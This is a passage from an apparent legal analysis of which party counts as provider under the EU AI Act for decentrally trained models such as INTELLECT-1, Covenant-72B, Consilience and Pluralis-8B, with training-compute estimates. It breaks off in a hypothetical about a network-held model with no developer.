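EleutherAI became a legal entity, a step that BigScience decided against. It began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe research conducted entirely in public, which anyone could watch or join at any stage. Some of the co-authors gave EleutherAI as their only affiliation, although it was not yet a legal entity. In 2023 it became a non-profit institute.

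For models released since then, a regulator no longer needs to decide whether an informal group is an "other body". The institute can own a name, employ someone to update documents and receive formal information requests. It can also pay fines from its own funds, which gives volunteers some protection. Its duties remain when a contributor leaves.

The provider of older models is harder to identify. The informal group supplied them first, and founding an institute later does not change that. If the institute kept offering them under the same name, a regulator would probably treat it as the provider, and the institute would have trouble arguing that it had no connection to them.

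The Blue Guide's test depends on the activity, not the legal form, so incorporation does not by itself make a release commercial. But an institute with paid staff can release models regularly and attract companies as donors, and both would count toward a business context. Incorporating to protect volunteers may therefore also make the Act more likely to apply to a group's models.

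## INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2, company projects on contributed computers

BigScience spread its decisions across hundreds of volunteers, which makes it hard to say who BLOOM's provider is. INTELLECT-1 also relied on outsiders, but its provider is easy to identify because one company, Prime Intellect, ran the project and published the model. It is less clear whether the people who supplied the computers have duties of their own.

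### Who ran INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect made most of the decisions that shaped the model. It chose the design and, in its launch post, *INTELLECT–1*, called the training data "our curated data mix". Elie Bakouch of Hugging Face helped compose that mix. For the last fifth of the run, the team raised the share of FineWeb-Edu to 80% and dropped two of the other four datasets. Seven of the technical report's 12 authors worked at Prime Intellect, three at Arcee AI, and one each at Hugging Face and Together AI.

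The 30 compute contributors supplied machines in five countries on three continents. Jaghouar and colleagues started with four machines and ran at most 14 at once over 42 days in October and November 2024. Each machine had eight H100 chips. The number of contributors is slightly uncertain because the model card, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1* (2024), lists only 28, including Prime Intellect itself.

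Prime Intellect invited anyone to contribute through its platform, and promised to make it easier later for people to connect their own hardware. In its founding announcement, the company described the platform as a source of chips available on demand or for fixed periods. Some contributors therefore probably rented the servers they contributed.

A stranger could hardly have joined without the company noticing, because all the machines shared one private network and the team added new ones only every few days. To add one, the team paused the whole run for 30 to 60 minutes while the new machine downloaded the model from a machine already in the run. Contributors therefore held the full weights during training. Prime Intellect published the finished model from its own Hugging Face account on 29 November 2024, under the Apache 2.0 license.

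### A provider whose model is too small

Prime Intellect fits every part of the EU definition. It is a company, it directed the development, and it was the first to supply the model, under its own name. The release was free but probably still a commercial activity, since the company used the launch post to promote its platform and announce a future marketplace for computing power.

The provider's duties presumably do not arise, however, because INTELLECT-1 is below the 10^23 threshold, and fine-tuning does not close the gap. The team carried out 16 fine-tuning runs on up to 3.3 billion tokens each. Even if every run went through its data three times, as the most successful one did, the total for the model's 10.2 billion parameters would be:

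6 × 10.2 × 10^9 × (10^12 + 16 × 3 × 3.3 × 10^9) ≈ 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP

Eight further runs, which adjusted the model to human preferences, would have needed more than 450 billion tokens between them to reach the threshold.

The team also trained INTELLECT-1 to imitate outputs of Llama-3.1-405B, a far larger model from Meta. Counting the computation used to train that model would put INTELLECT-1 well over the threshold, but the European Commission excludes a "parent" model's training computation in such cases, even from the broader count it uses for systemic risk.

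INTELLECT-1 is also unlikely to qualify as an unusually general small model. Before fine-tuning, it scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, where random guessing would get 25%.

### What a compute contributor is responsible for

If Prime Intellect trained a larger model in the same way and passed 10^23 FLOP, a contributor's position under the EU definition would depend on what it did besides contributing computing power.

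| What the contributor does | Does it develop the model? | Is it the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Lends machines, or rents them out | probably not | no |
| Also chooses data or fine-tunes the model | yes | no |
| Co-owns the model and helps decide on its release | probably | perhaps, as part of the group |
| Also helps develop the model and releases it jointly under its own name | yes | yes on the wording, though the Commission might look only to the coordinator |
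| Publishes the weights itself before the official release | arguable | only if it does so commercially and under its own name |

"Develops" more naturally describes the people who decide what a model will be than those who lend machines to train it. An INTELLECT-1 contributor ran the company's software on the company's data, with settings the company had fixed. The provider's duties also require control over the training, since someone who lends a server for a week cannot document it or set a copyright policy. There is still a case for calling contributors developers, because their machines calculated the changes to the weights and INTELLECT-1 would not have existed without them.

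Whether lending a server counts as developing matters only on the literal reading of Article 3(3), under which every developer is a provider. If it did count, anyone who lent a server could owe all of a provider's duties, which is a good reason to read "develops" narrowly.

Payment does not change the contributor's position. The definition refers to payment only for supplying the model, not for making it. Even a company that develops an entire model for a client is not the provider if the client releases it, and a contributor paid only for computing time has a weaker connection to the model than that company does.

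Ownership could matter more. In its founding announcement, the company promised that people who contributed computing power, money or code would "share in their ownership and benefits". If contributors owned a model together and voted on its release, they would resemble a consortium that has a model developed for it, and the group could be the provider. The model card for INTELLECT-1 credits the contributors but doesn't mention any ownership share.

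Arcee AI lent machines and, according to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-1 Release*, also worked with Prime Intellect on the fine-tuning. Arcee AI therefore helped develop the model in any ordinary sense, as did Hugging Face's researcher, who helped with the data. Neither Arcee AI nor Hugging Face became the provider, because Prime Intellect released the model under its own name.

If Arcee AI and Prime Intellect had published INTELLECT-1 together as a product of both companies, each would have met every part of the definition. The Commission might still have treated only Prime Intellect as the provider, because it coordinated the work. A credit on the model card or a mention among the launch partners differs from a joint release because it acknowledges a company's help without presenting the model as that company's product.

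### The comparison with a cloud company

A cloud company that rents out servers is in much the same position as an ordinary contributor. It supplies the hardware, and its customer decides what to train and whether to release the model. If supplying hardware counted as developing, the largest cloud companies would be developers of many models that their customers designed.

The Commission's examples do not mention suppliers of computing power. In the closest example, repository hosts do not count as providers, and a supplier of servers is even less involved in a release than a host is.

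INTELLECT-1's contributors knew which model they were supporting, whereas a cloud company may not know what its customers are training. This knowledge could matter under other laws, such as those on liability for harm, but the definition in Article 3(3) does not depend on what a supplier knew. The result is similar in California and New York if the coordinator counts as the user of the contributed machines, as in the invented run with 300 contributors.

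A cloud company can still become a provider by commissioning a model and releasing it in the EU under its own brand.

### INTELLECT-2 and its invited contributors

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes further training of QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside contributors' computers produced answers to mathematics and programming problems, and a central cluster used these answers to adjust the model's weights. Epoch AI puts the number of contributed machines at more than 800.

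Prime Intellect closely controlled this process. It chose the base model and the 285,000 problems, and a formula assigned each machine its problems so that contributors couldn't pick the easy ones. A contributor's software checked the machine, registered it and waited for an invitation from a central server. Validators tested samples of the answers for signs that a machine had used the wrong model or cut an answer short. They rejected bad files, and the system expelled the machines that had sent them.

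Jaghouar and colleagues call the network permissionless, although each machine needed an invitation, which the server seems to have sent automatically. A shared ledger recorded who owned the training run separately from who had contributed to it, which is good evidence that the contributors were not joint owners. Contributors received the full weights after each update, a download of about 62 GB, but only the central cluster could change the official version.

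Producing answers is further removed from developing a model than calculating updates is. For models outside the systemic-risk class, the European Commission counts only computation that contributes "directly" to changes in the weights, which arguably excludes the contributors' work. For systemic-risk models, it also counts the computation used to produce privately held training data, including answers that the developer generated and then discarded.

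### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of additional data takes more compute for a larger model. The Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

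To apply the rule to INTELLECT-2, assume that Alibaba trained the base model on 18 trillion tokens, the figure usually given for the Qwen 2.5 family to which it belongs:

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

A third of this is about 1.2 × 10^24.

The added training has an upper limit. Each step used 4,096 answers of at most 32,768 tokens, or about 134 million tokens in all. A step took at least 21 minutes, so no more than 960 steps fit into the two weeks of training:

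6 × 32 × 10^9 × 134 × 10^6 × 960 ≈ 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP

| | FLOP | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.5 × 10^24 | 100% |
| One-third threshold | 1.2 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Added training, at most | 2.5 × 10^22 | 0.7% |
| Added training plus the contributors' answers, at most | 1.4 × 10^23 | 4% |

The last row uses the technical report's estimate that producing the answers took 4.5 times as much computation as the training itself. Even with this computation included, INTELLECT-2 stays far below the threshold. It would cross the threshold only if Alibaba had trained the base model on fewer than about 2 trillion tokens.

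The performance figures also suggest that the training changed the base model only slightly. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 76.6% for the base model, and was slightly worse at following instructions. Prime Intellect is therefore probably not the provider of INTELLECT-2, although it directed the training and put its name on the model.

If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22), or a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. INTELLECT-2's added training would fall below the lower threshold on its own, but could exceed it if the computation used to generate the contributors' answers counted. Prime Intellect could estimate the base model's training compute, so these thresholds do not apply to INTELLECT-2.

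A modifier that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added, and nobody has to document changes that fall below it. This gap matters little for INTELLECT-2, because Prime Intellect published the data and code voluntarily. But the rule compares each modification with the original model, so several groups could transform a model one after another without any of them becoming its provider.

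### INTELLECT-3 and the return to one cluster

Prime Intellect trained its next model on a single cluster instead of contributed machines. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training used 512 H200 chips over two months and started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the company Z.ai.

According to the INTELLECT-3 paper, the company linked the 64 training machines with a 400-gigabit network because the slowest exchanges of updates between machines limit the speed of training. This is a reason to keep the machines that adjust the weights together, but it does not fully explain why outsiders contributed no computers. The company had already adjusted INTELLECT-2's weights centrally and used outsiders only to produce answers, and the software for INTELLECT-3 could also spread the work of producing answers over several clusters. Outsiders could still take part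 by submitting training tasks to a public hub that the company runs.

INTELLECT-3 had no compute contributors, so Prime Intellect is the only candidate for developer, but the one-third rule is harder to apply. At half the peak speed that the Commission assumes for the similar H100, the cluster could have performed about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 60 days, including trial runs and the production of answers. If the work was divided as it was for INTELLECT-2, adjusting the weights took about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. GLM-4.5-Air uses 12 billion of its parameters for each token, so this would exceed a third of the original training compute only if Z.ai had used fewer than about 10 trillion tokens. Developers often use more than that, so Prime Intellect is probably not the provider of INTELLECT-3 as a modified model. If all the cluster's work counted, Prime Intellect would be the provider unless Z.ai had used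 at least 55 trillion tokens.

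## Covenant-72B, trained by paid contributors whose coordinator left the network

Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3. Covenant AI instead opened its run to anyone with suitable machines and paid the contributors in cryptocurrency. It is probably the provider of the resulting model, Covenant-72B, under the EU AI Act. A month after the run ended, Covenant AI left the network that had paid the contributors. Other people took its place there, but they did not take over its duties for the model.

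### How the run worked

Covenant AI trained the model on Bittensor, which Weiss (2025) describes as a decentralized network of AI projects with its own cryptocurrency, TAO. Each project, called a subnet, also has its own token. Investors who put TAO into a subnet receive its token, and subnets that attract more TAO get more of the newly issued coins, known as emissions, according to BlockEden.xyz (2025). In effect, investors decide how much each project can pay its contributors. Covenant AI ran three subnets and used Subnet 3, then called Templar, to train the model.

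Contributors could join without approval. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, explains that each contributor opened an online storage folder and posted its location and a reading key on Bittensor's public ledger. Software called Gauntlet then scored the contributor's updates, and the scores determined whose work entered the model and who earned tokens. Because a test on a small batch of text is noisy, Gauntlet kept a running skill rating for each contributor, much as online games do for players. It also rescaled the updates so that no single participant could dominate the average.

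The scoring was automatic, but people directed the run. The team chose the model's design and its training text. When fewer machines joined than expected, it lengthened the training schedule. When progress stalled near the end, it reduced α, which sets how far the shared model moves each round, from 1 to 0.65. It also shortened the time allowed per round when contributors found ways to work faster. After the run, the team fine-tuned a chat version on 14.8 billion tokens without using the network.

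The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Lidin and colleagues measured 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 in the same setup. Covenant-72B scored 62.5% before the last 1.3% of training, when the team switched to a higher-quality mix of text. The improvement depended on the team's choice of data, although the contributors' machines did the calculations.

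### Twenty contributors or seventy

The model card by Lidin and colleagues gives the number of participants as "20+", while press reports such as Unchained's put it above 70. The lower figure is close to the number of contributors active in an average round, and the higher one counts the network identifiers used to contribute over the whole run.

Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound on the number of contributors, because an identifier can pass to a new owner without changing. But one person could hold several identifiers, so the number of people is unknown.

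The contributors were probably not hobbyists. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* mentions "commodity GPUs and ordinary home internet connections", but each participant needed at least eight B200 chips, which few people have at home. Many may have rented servers in data centers, hoping to earn more in tokens than they paid in rent.

### The dispute of April 2026

On 9 April 2026 Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the team was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports the statement, in which Dare argued that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled a network that was supposed to have no controller. Three people jointly approve Bittensor's upgrades, and Dare claimed that Steeves dominated the other two. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending emissions to Covenant AI's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its own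 channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete and selling tokens to pressure the team.

Steeves replied the next day and denied having any power to suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they were not running, and that this affected emissions as any other holder's sale would. He acknowledged temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim about upgrades.

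Both men had money at stake. TAO Daily reports that Dare sold subnet tokens worth about $10 million within hours of the announcement, and Steeves had invested in the subnets. Their accounts are still useful where they agree, or where one of them left a claim unanswered.

| Matter | Who controlled it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Network upgrades | three signatories, perhaps dominated by Steeves | Dare's claim, which Steeves left unanswered |
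| Emissions to the subnets | token holders, through their trades, or Steeves directly | the two accounts conflict |
| Moderation of the channel | Dare, but Steeves could intervene | Steeves's own admission |
| Model design, data and training schedule | Covenant AI | its technical report |
| Release of the weights | Covenant AI | its Hugging Face account |

Unchained also reports a claim, from a site that published whistleblowers' documents, that 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled. If that is correct, Dare's description of the network is largely right. But Steeves could control the network without controlling the model. Even on Dare's account, Steeves could cut off the money for a run, and neither man suggested that Steeves had chosen Covenant-72B's data or decided when to publish the model.

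### Who the provider is

Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so it counts as a general-purpose AI model under the European Commission's indicative test. The token count behind that figure is an estimate, because contributors sent only their updates and could change how fast their machines worked. The model would fall below the test's threshold of 10^23 FLOP only if the true count were under about 230 billion tokens, roughly a fifth of the estimate. Its training compute is far below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 1/200 of the threshold in the California and New York laws.

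Covenant AI fits the definition well. It directed the development, published the weights from an account called "1Covenant" and named the model after itself. The release was more clearly commercial than BLOOM's, because the team earned its income from emissions and was promoting its subnets to investors. Covenant AI's legal form is less certain. The Block calls it a company, but in *Checkpoint-One* it calls itself "a community". If it has no legal personality, the Commission would have to treat either it as an "other body" or the people who run it as the developer.

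**The network's controllers** are weaker candidates. One could argue that Bittensor had the model developed, since its emissions paid for the work. Another subnet owner, quoted by TAO Daily under the name Fish, claimed that Steeves had built the first version of Templar and given Dare the key to the subnet. If so, Steeves was an early code author and a backer, but he was not the provider, because he did not release the model or put his name on it.

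**The contributors** are in much the same position as INTELLECT-1's, and being paid in tokens does not change it.

**The token holders** could move money toward or away from Subnet 3, which makes them closer to investors than to developers. Steeves recalled that Bittensor had once planned to let them elect the team in charge of a subnet but postponed this to give subnet owners more control. The holders therefore had no formal vote on who ran the project when Covenant AI released the model. They might still be liable as partners, depending on national law.

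The holders' position may differ for later models. After Covenant AI left, Steeves proposed requiring subnet owners to commit tokens for the long term, and letting investors shift their support to another team, "or agent". Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports that an upgrade called Conviction, which appears to implement this idea, has gone live. If holders can replace the coordinator during a run, a regulator would have to establish who was in charge on the day of release. Holders who also decided on the release would look more like members of a consortium.

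### The first upload and later copies

An uploader becomes the provider only if it meets the whole definition. Covenant AI met it because it developed the model and uploaded it under its own name. An employee or volunteer who uploads a model for a project does not become the provider, because the project supplies the model.

Covenant AI first supplied the model before training had finished. It launched the run on 12 September 2025 and soon put an early checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished weights, on Hugging Face. That checkpoint belongs to the same model as the finished weights, but it may not yet have counted as general-purpose, because the run passed 10^23 FLOP only about a fifth of the way through. Either way, the first supply came after 2 August 2025, so Covenant AI does not have until August 2027 to comply, as BLOOM's provider does.

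Contributors held full copies even earlier. Sharing weights to train them is still development, although someone could argue that the model was publicly available from the first day because anyone could join.

Other accounts have since copied the finished model. Hugging Face's file history for one copy contains the line "Duplicate from 1Covenant/Covenant-72B", and the model card by Lidin and colleagues also appears on GitCode, another repository host. The people who made these copies are not providers, because they did not develop the model or have it developed, and they were not the first to supply it.

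Under the Act, "making available" covers any supply of a model in the course of a commercial activity, while "placing on the market" covers only the first such supply in the EU. The definition of a provider uses the second term. This is practical because someone who copies the weights knows only what the developer has published about the training, and a hundred copies would otherwise create a hundred providers, all documenting the same model.

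A later uploader can still acquire duties in some cases:

| What the uploader does | Result under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Copies the weights unchanged | not a provider |
| Compresses them to run on smaller machines | not normally a provider, since this takes little or no training |
| Trains the model on more than about 370 billion further tokens | probably the provider of the modified version |
| Builds the model into a chatbot and sells it | may be the provider of the chatbot, but not of the model |
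| Publishes leaked weights before the developer does | unclear, and possibly no provider at all |

The figure in the third row is a third of the original token count, which corresponds to the Commission's one-third rule for modifications.

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system already on the market becomes that system's provider. The rule does not mention general-purpose models, so someone who renamed a copy of Covenant-72B would probably not become its provider. Users might then have trouble finding the actual provider.

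### What the repository host owes

Under the European Commission's repository example, Hugging Face does not become the provider by storing the model. It does not have to write a training summary or check whether the uploader has written one. The Commission's powers to demand changes or a recall also apply to providers, so it could use them to order Covenant AI, but not Hugging Face, to withdraw the model.

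Hosts have duties under other laws, including the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to give people a way to report illegal content. A host can become liable if it knows about such content and leaves it online. The act defines illegal content broadly, as information that does not comply with EU or national law. A model without a required training summary might fit that definition, but this is uncertain. A formal notice from the AI Office would at least give a host a strong reason to act.

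### Whether token rewards are monetization

Covenant AI released the model under the Apache 2.0 license, which satisfies the license condition for the open-source exemption. The exemption also requires that the provider not monetize the model, which is harder to show because Covenant-72B involved a lot of money.

Section 4.2 of the Commission's guidelines mainly covers what users must give in return for the model. It counts fees, advertising, compulsory support contracts and, in general, demands for users' personal data. Token rewards, by contrast, go from the network to the people who helped build the model. They are a production cost, like wages, and a user can download Covenant-72B without owning any tokens.

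The counterargument is that the Commission wants "monetisation" to cover more than a price, and Covenant AI plainly benefited from the release. The free model worked somewhat like an advertisement for its maker's tokens. TAO Times' *Breaking of the Covenant* puts the rise in the total value of Subnet 3's tokens at $20 million to $100 million after the model's success.

This argument is too broad. A listed company's shares may also rise when it publishes a good open model, and if that counted as monetization, few companies could use the exemption. The Commission's advertising example also depends on users having no other way to get the model, whereas Covenant AI put its weights on a public repository. The exemption therefore probably still applies, but it would not if users had to hold or spend tokens to get the weights, or if the license required payment above a certain scale.

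Token income can still help to show that the release was a commercial activity, which is a separate test.

The documentation is a less obvious weakness. To qualify, a provider must publish information on how to use the model, including its limitations. Covenant AI's model card has sample code, technical specifications and test scores, but no section on limitations. The technical report includes sample answers with their errors left in, which may help meet the requirement, but adding a short limitations section to the card would remove the doubt.

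### Who keeps the documents current

Leaving Bittensor did not end Covenant AI's duties. The Act imposes them on whoever placed the model on the market and has no procedure for resigning as a provider. Dare said the team would continue its work elsewhere. The network's remaining operators did not become providers of Covenant-72B by taking over the subnet where Covenant AI had trained it.

If the open-source exemption applies, Covenant AI has little to maintain beyond the copyright policy and the public summary of the training content. It must update the summary when the Commission's template requires it.

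The legal effect of further training depends on who does it. If Covenant AI continued to train the model on another network, it would still be the same model, and Covenant AI would have to update the summary. If Subnet 3's new operators had trained it further, they would have become providers only if they exceeded the one-third threshold, and only for their own changes. Instead, they started again with a much smaller model.

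The gap would be more serious if the coordinator dissolved. Copies of the model would stay online, but there might be nobody to correct the summary or answer the AI Office. Bittensor's ledger would help only partly, because it records who contributed and when, but each contributor controlled the storage holding their own updates and could delete them. A project can reduce this risk by giving a second organization its records in advance and a contractual duty to maintain them. That would keep the documents current, but it would not by itself make that organization the provider.

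### Teutonic and the trillion-parameter plan

Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3 under the name Teutonic. According to TAO Daily, he wrote, "We are going to train 1 Trillion," meaning a far larger model with a trillion parameters. On 22 April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* put the run about four weeks away.

No such model appears to have been released by early December. The subnet had by then produced a much smaller one, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Despite its name, that model has 8.6 billion parameters. A larger design, with 110 billion parameters, appeared in August as a starting point for a future run. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes its weights as random and not yet trained.

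The trillion-parameter plan did not include a token count, so its training compute can only be estimated as a range. If the model used every parameter for every token, it would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 17 trillion, roughly as many as Apertus 1.5 used. If it used the same share of its parameters per token as the 110-billion design, about 7%, it would need about 25 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. The plan could therefore have produced a systemic-risk model, or a frontier model under American law, but the parameter count alone is not enough to determine this.

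The compute used to train Teutonic-I is also unknown, because of how the subnet trained it. Contributors competed to improve the current best model, the "king", and a challenger that beat it by a clear enough margin replaced it. About nine in ten challengers lost, and their work never reached the final weights. The published version was the 191st king. To pass 10^23 FLOP, the winning line of models would have needed about 1.9 trillion tokens, or an average of 10 billion per king, not counting any training that produced the first one. Even below that level, Teutonic-I might count as unusually general, since it averaged 62.3% on 11 tests, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B.

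Dendrite Holdings is the most likely provider, because it published the model from its account and seems to have had it developed through the competition. Steeves is closer to the development this time, as the first of four people named in the model's citation. The contributors also did more than Covenant-72B's contributors did, since they chose their own data, methods and hardware.

Some contributors also published full versions under their own accounts. devlegend (2026) had one, *teutonic_hotkey14*, online by 19 July, two weeks before the contest produced its best model. If contributors had to publish their entries to compete, they were arguably supplying them on the project's behalf. If they published on their own initiative, each contributor that had changed the model enough and was acting commercially might be the provider of its own version.

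Even if Dendrite Holdings accepted the role of provider, it would struggle to meet the legal duties. A training summary would have to cover the data that up to 191 successive winners each chose independently. Dendrite Holdings has not even named the 12 datasets it used to judge the contest.

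## Psyche and Protocol Learning, runs directed by software

Covenant AI scored its contributors automatically, but its staff still adjusted the training by hand. Two other projects are designed to need less human involvement. Psyche, from Nous Research, uses a program on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain) to direct the training run. Protocol Learning, from Pluralis Research, splits a model so that no participant holds all its weights. If any existing design can produce a model without a developer, it is probably one of these.

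### What Psyche's program does

The program is a smart contract, meaning code that runs on the blockchain itself, in this case Solana. Nous calls it the "coordinator", but it is neither a person nor a body, so it cannot have legal duties. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes how it takes a run through repeated "epochs" of, for example, 500 training steps:

1. The program keeps a list of participating machines and waits until enough have connected.
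2. Each machine downloads the full current model, from Hugging Face or from other participants. If too many drop out, the program goes back to waiting.
3. The program supplies a random number that determines which data each machine trains on. The machines exchange their results directly with each other.
4. Some machines, which the program picks at random, act as witnesses. They confirm that the others are active and send the program short proofs.
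5. The program starts the next step. It ends the epoch early if too few witnesses respond or too few machines remain.
6. At the end of the epoch, some of the machines upload the model to Hugging Face and send the program its address.

Nobody has to approve these steps, but checking the work still requires human judgment. The witnesses' proofs mainly show that a machine shared its results, not that the results are right. To check the results, another machine repeats the work and compares its own results with the first machine's. Even when both machines do the work correctly, their results never match exactly, because chips round numbers differently and each copy of the model varies slightly. Somebody therefore has to decide how much difference to allow. If the limit is too strict, the program rejects correct work, and if it is too loose, an attacker can gradually steer the model. Nous described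 practical verification as an open problem.

In *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, Nous Research planned to screen and whitelist the suppliers of computers for its test network, so admission would not be left entirely to the program. It planned to open the network to everyone later.

### What people still decide

Consilience, the first model that Nous trained on Psyche, shows how much the program leaves to people.

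- Settings: Nous chose a model with 40 billion parameters and about 20 trillion tokens of training text from three public datasets. It removed some less common languages and repeated the computer code about five times. It also planned to skip the usual final phase on selected text, which it thought might limit the model's creativity.
- Funding: Nous has outside investors. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), many of its researchers initially opposed using a blockchain, so even the choice to put a program in charge was a contested human decision.
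- Pausing and upgrading: The program pauses by itself when machines drop out. Nous's description of the design does not identify who can stop a run or replace the program by hand. On Solana, whoever holds a program's upgrade key can normally change its code, unless they have given up the key. Another company, LambdaClass, helps to develop Psyche, according to LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*.
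- Publication: Machines upload unfinished versions automatically, but Nous planned the official releases. There were to be two, one without the final phase and one with it.

### How Consilience ended

At its planned size, Consilience would have been the largest collaborative model after Apertus:

6 × 40 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

It seems to have stopped far short of that. Nous Research announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run had proved the method and that the company was moving on to other models. The announcement gives no token count or plan for a final release. Epoch AI places Consilience and two smaller models between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Even the top of that range is only an eighth of the planned compute, or about 2.5 trillion tokens. Consilience is probably at the top, since the other two models have only 8 billion and 10 billion parameters. If so,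 it is large enough to count as a general-purpose AI model in the EU, though far below the American threshold.

In the same announcement, Nous wrote that Psyche's runs proceed "with no human intermediary". This fairly describes the steps within a run, but Nous decided when Consilience had served its purpose and what to train next, including a new version of its Hermes model built on a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance.

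Nous later trained Hermes 4.3 twice, once on Psyche with 24 machines or groups of machines and once in the conventional way. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the Psyche version did better on a set of tests. The EU's rules on modified models may leave the original developer responsible for both versions. Either way, the same party should be responsible for both, because moving the coordination to a blockchain did not change who chose the goal and the data.

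On these facts, Nous is the natural candidate for Consilience's provider, because it designed and named the model and the machines uploaded unfinished versions for Nous's project.

### Splitting a model so that no one holds it

Every Psyche participant has a full copy of the model and could publish it. Protocol Learning is meant to prevent that. Pluralis had raised $7.6 million by March 2025 (Weiss, 2025, *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*).

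Each of Pluralis-8B's seven stages contains several of the model's 32 layers. The first stage turns each token into a list of 5,120 numbers. Each later stage alters the list and passes it on, until the last one predicts the next token and measures the error. Corrections then go back through the same machines.

For a passage of 4,096 tokens, one such transfer would take several seconds on a 200-megabit connection. Avraham and colleagues therefore built the model so that the part of each list that the next machine doesn't already have is always a combination of about 51 fixed directions. A machine sends only the amount of each direction, about 51 numbers per token, and the next machine uses these to rebuild that part exactly. This reduces the traffic by a factor of 100.

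Several machines hold copies of each stage. Every 20 steps they average a different 5% of their weights, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps.

A contributor who holds one middle stage has four of the 32 layers, which are useless on their own. Pluralis wants to go further and make it impossible to extract weights from a contributor's machine. People could then use the model only through the network, and the model's value would stay with the contributors, who are supposed to own it collectively.

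How they would divide that ownership remains unclear. Avraham and colleagues do not specify shares. Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow* describes points that contributors earn for computing and staying connected. These points count toward a public leaderboard, but the document attaches no ownership to them.

### What the 8-billion-parameter run showed

The run went well as a technical test. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the model still learned almost as well as a comparison model that Pluralis trained for a shorter time on a dedicated cluster. The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a conventional cluster would.

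The run depended on an operator, so it did not show that a model can be trained without one. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Only Pluralis's machines took part in the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps. After that, contributors could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages, kept four machines in every middle stage, and did all the averaging.

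Pluralis held the whole model because its machines covered all seven stages, although no single machine held all of it. Avraham and colleagues write in their summary that no single party ever possesses the full weights, which was true of each outside contributor but not of Pluralis.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. Early in the run, Pluralis put its own share at 92% on a live dashboard. The share later fell. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, the company had 8 machines in the first stage, 16 in the last and 20 in the middle. If all of them were equally fast, at about 504 teraFLOP per second, its share of the network's 39,749 was:

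(8 + 16 + 20) × 504 / 39,749 ≈ 56%

The company also controlled admission. It capped contributors at about 60 at a time and admitted 208 of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join. Machines needed a fast connection to the others, and Pluralis' *Agora Client* warns that the system routinely rejects machines outside North America. Admitted machines had to renew their credentials regularly, so Pluralis could remove a machine by refusing to renew its credentials.

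Pluralis has since changed the design. Its *What is Agora?* lists a September 2026 test of a 13-billion-parameter model in which machines passed their work directly to each other, without the central programs that had carried it between stages. But the new design also added a central component, since *Training Architecture* describes coordination through "a central service" that stores the machines' records.

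Pluralis is the developer of Pluralis-8B in the ordinary sense, but the model is so small that the EU's provider duties would not normally apply.

### Supplying a model through a network

A future network could keep a model's weights split among its participants after training and sell the model's answers. If 500 people each held one stage of the model and no one held all of it, the model could still be on the EU market. The European Commission counts access through an API as supply, even though API users never receive the weights.

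Who supplies Tern depends on how users reach it. A company that runs a website forwarding questions to the network supplies the model. It would also be the provider if it had Tern developed and offered it under its own name. A company that only connected to an existing network would be closer to a reseller.

Users might instead run software that contacts the machines directly and pays their owners through a smart contract. The owner of stage three then sells a service but not a model, since stage three cannot produce an answer by itself. The owners supply Tern only as a group. The Commission would have to treat them as an "other body", find someone who coordinates them, or conclude that Tern has no provider.

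Restricting Tern to its contributors might not avoid the problem. If anyone in the EU can join and receive answers in return for computing power, the network looks much like a business that accepts payment in kind.

### The case that no one is the developer

Suppose also that Tern's launcher gave up every key on the first day. The people who wrote the training software published a general tool, and nobody treats those who write such tools as the developers of every model that others train with them. The contributors only supplied machines. The program admitted them, assigned the data and checked the results, but it is not a person. No one can inspect the full weights, change them or switch the model off.

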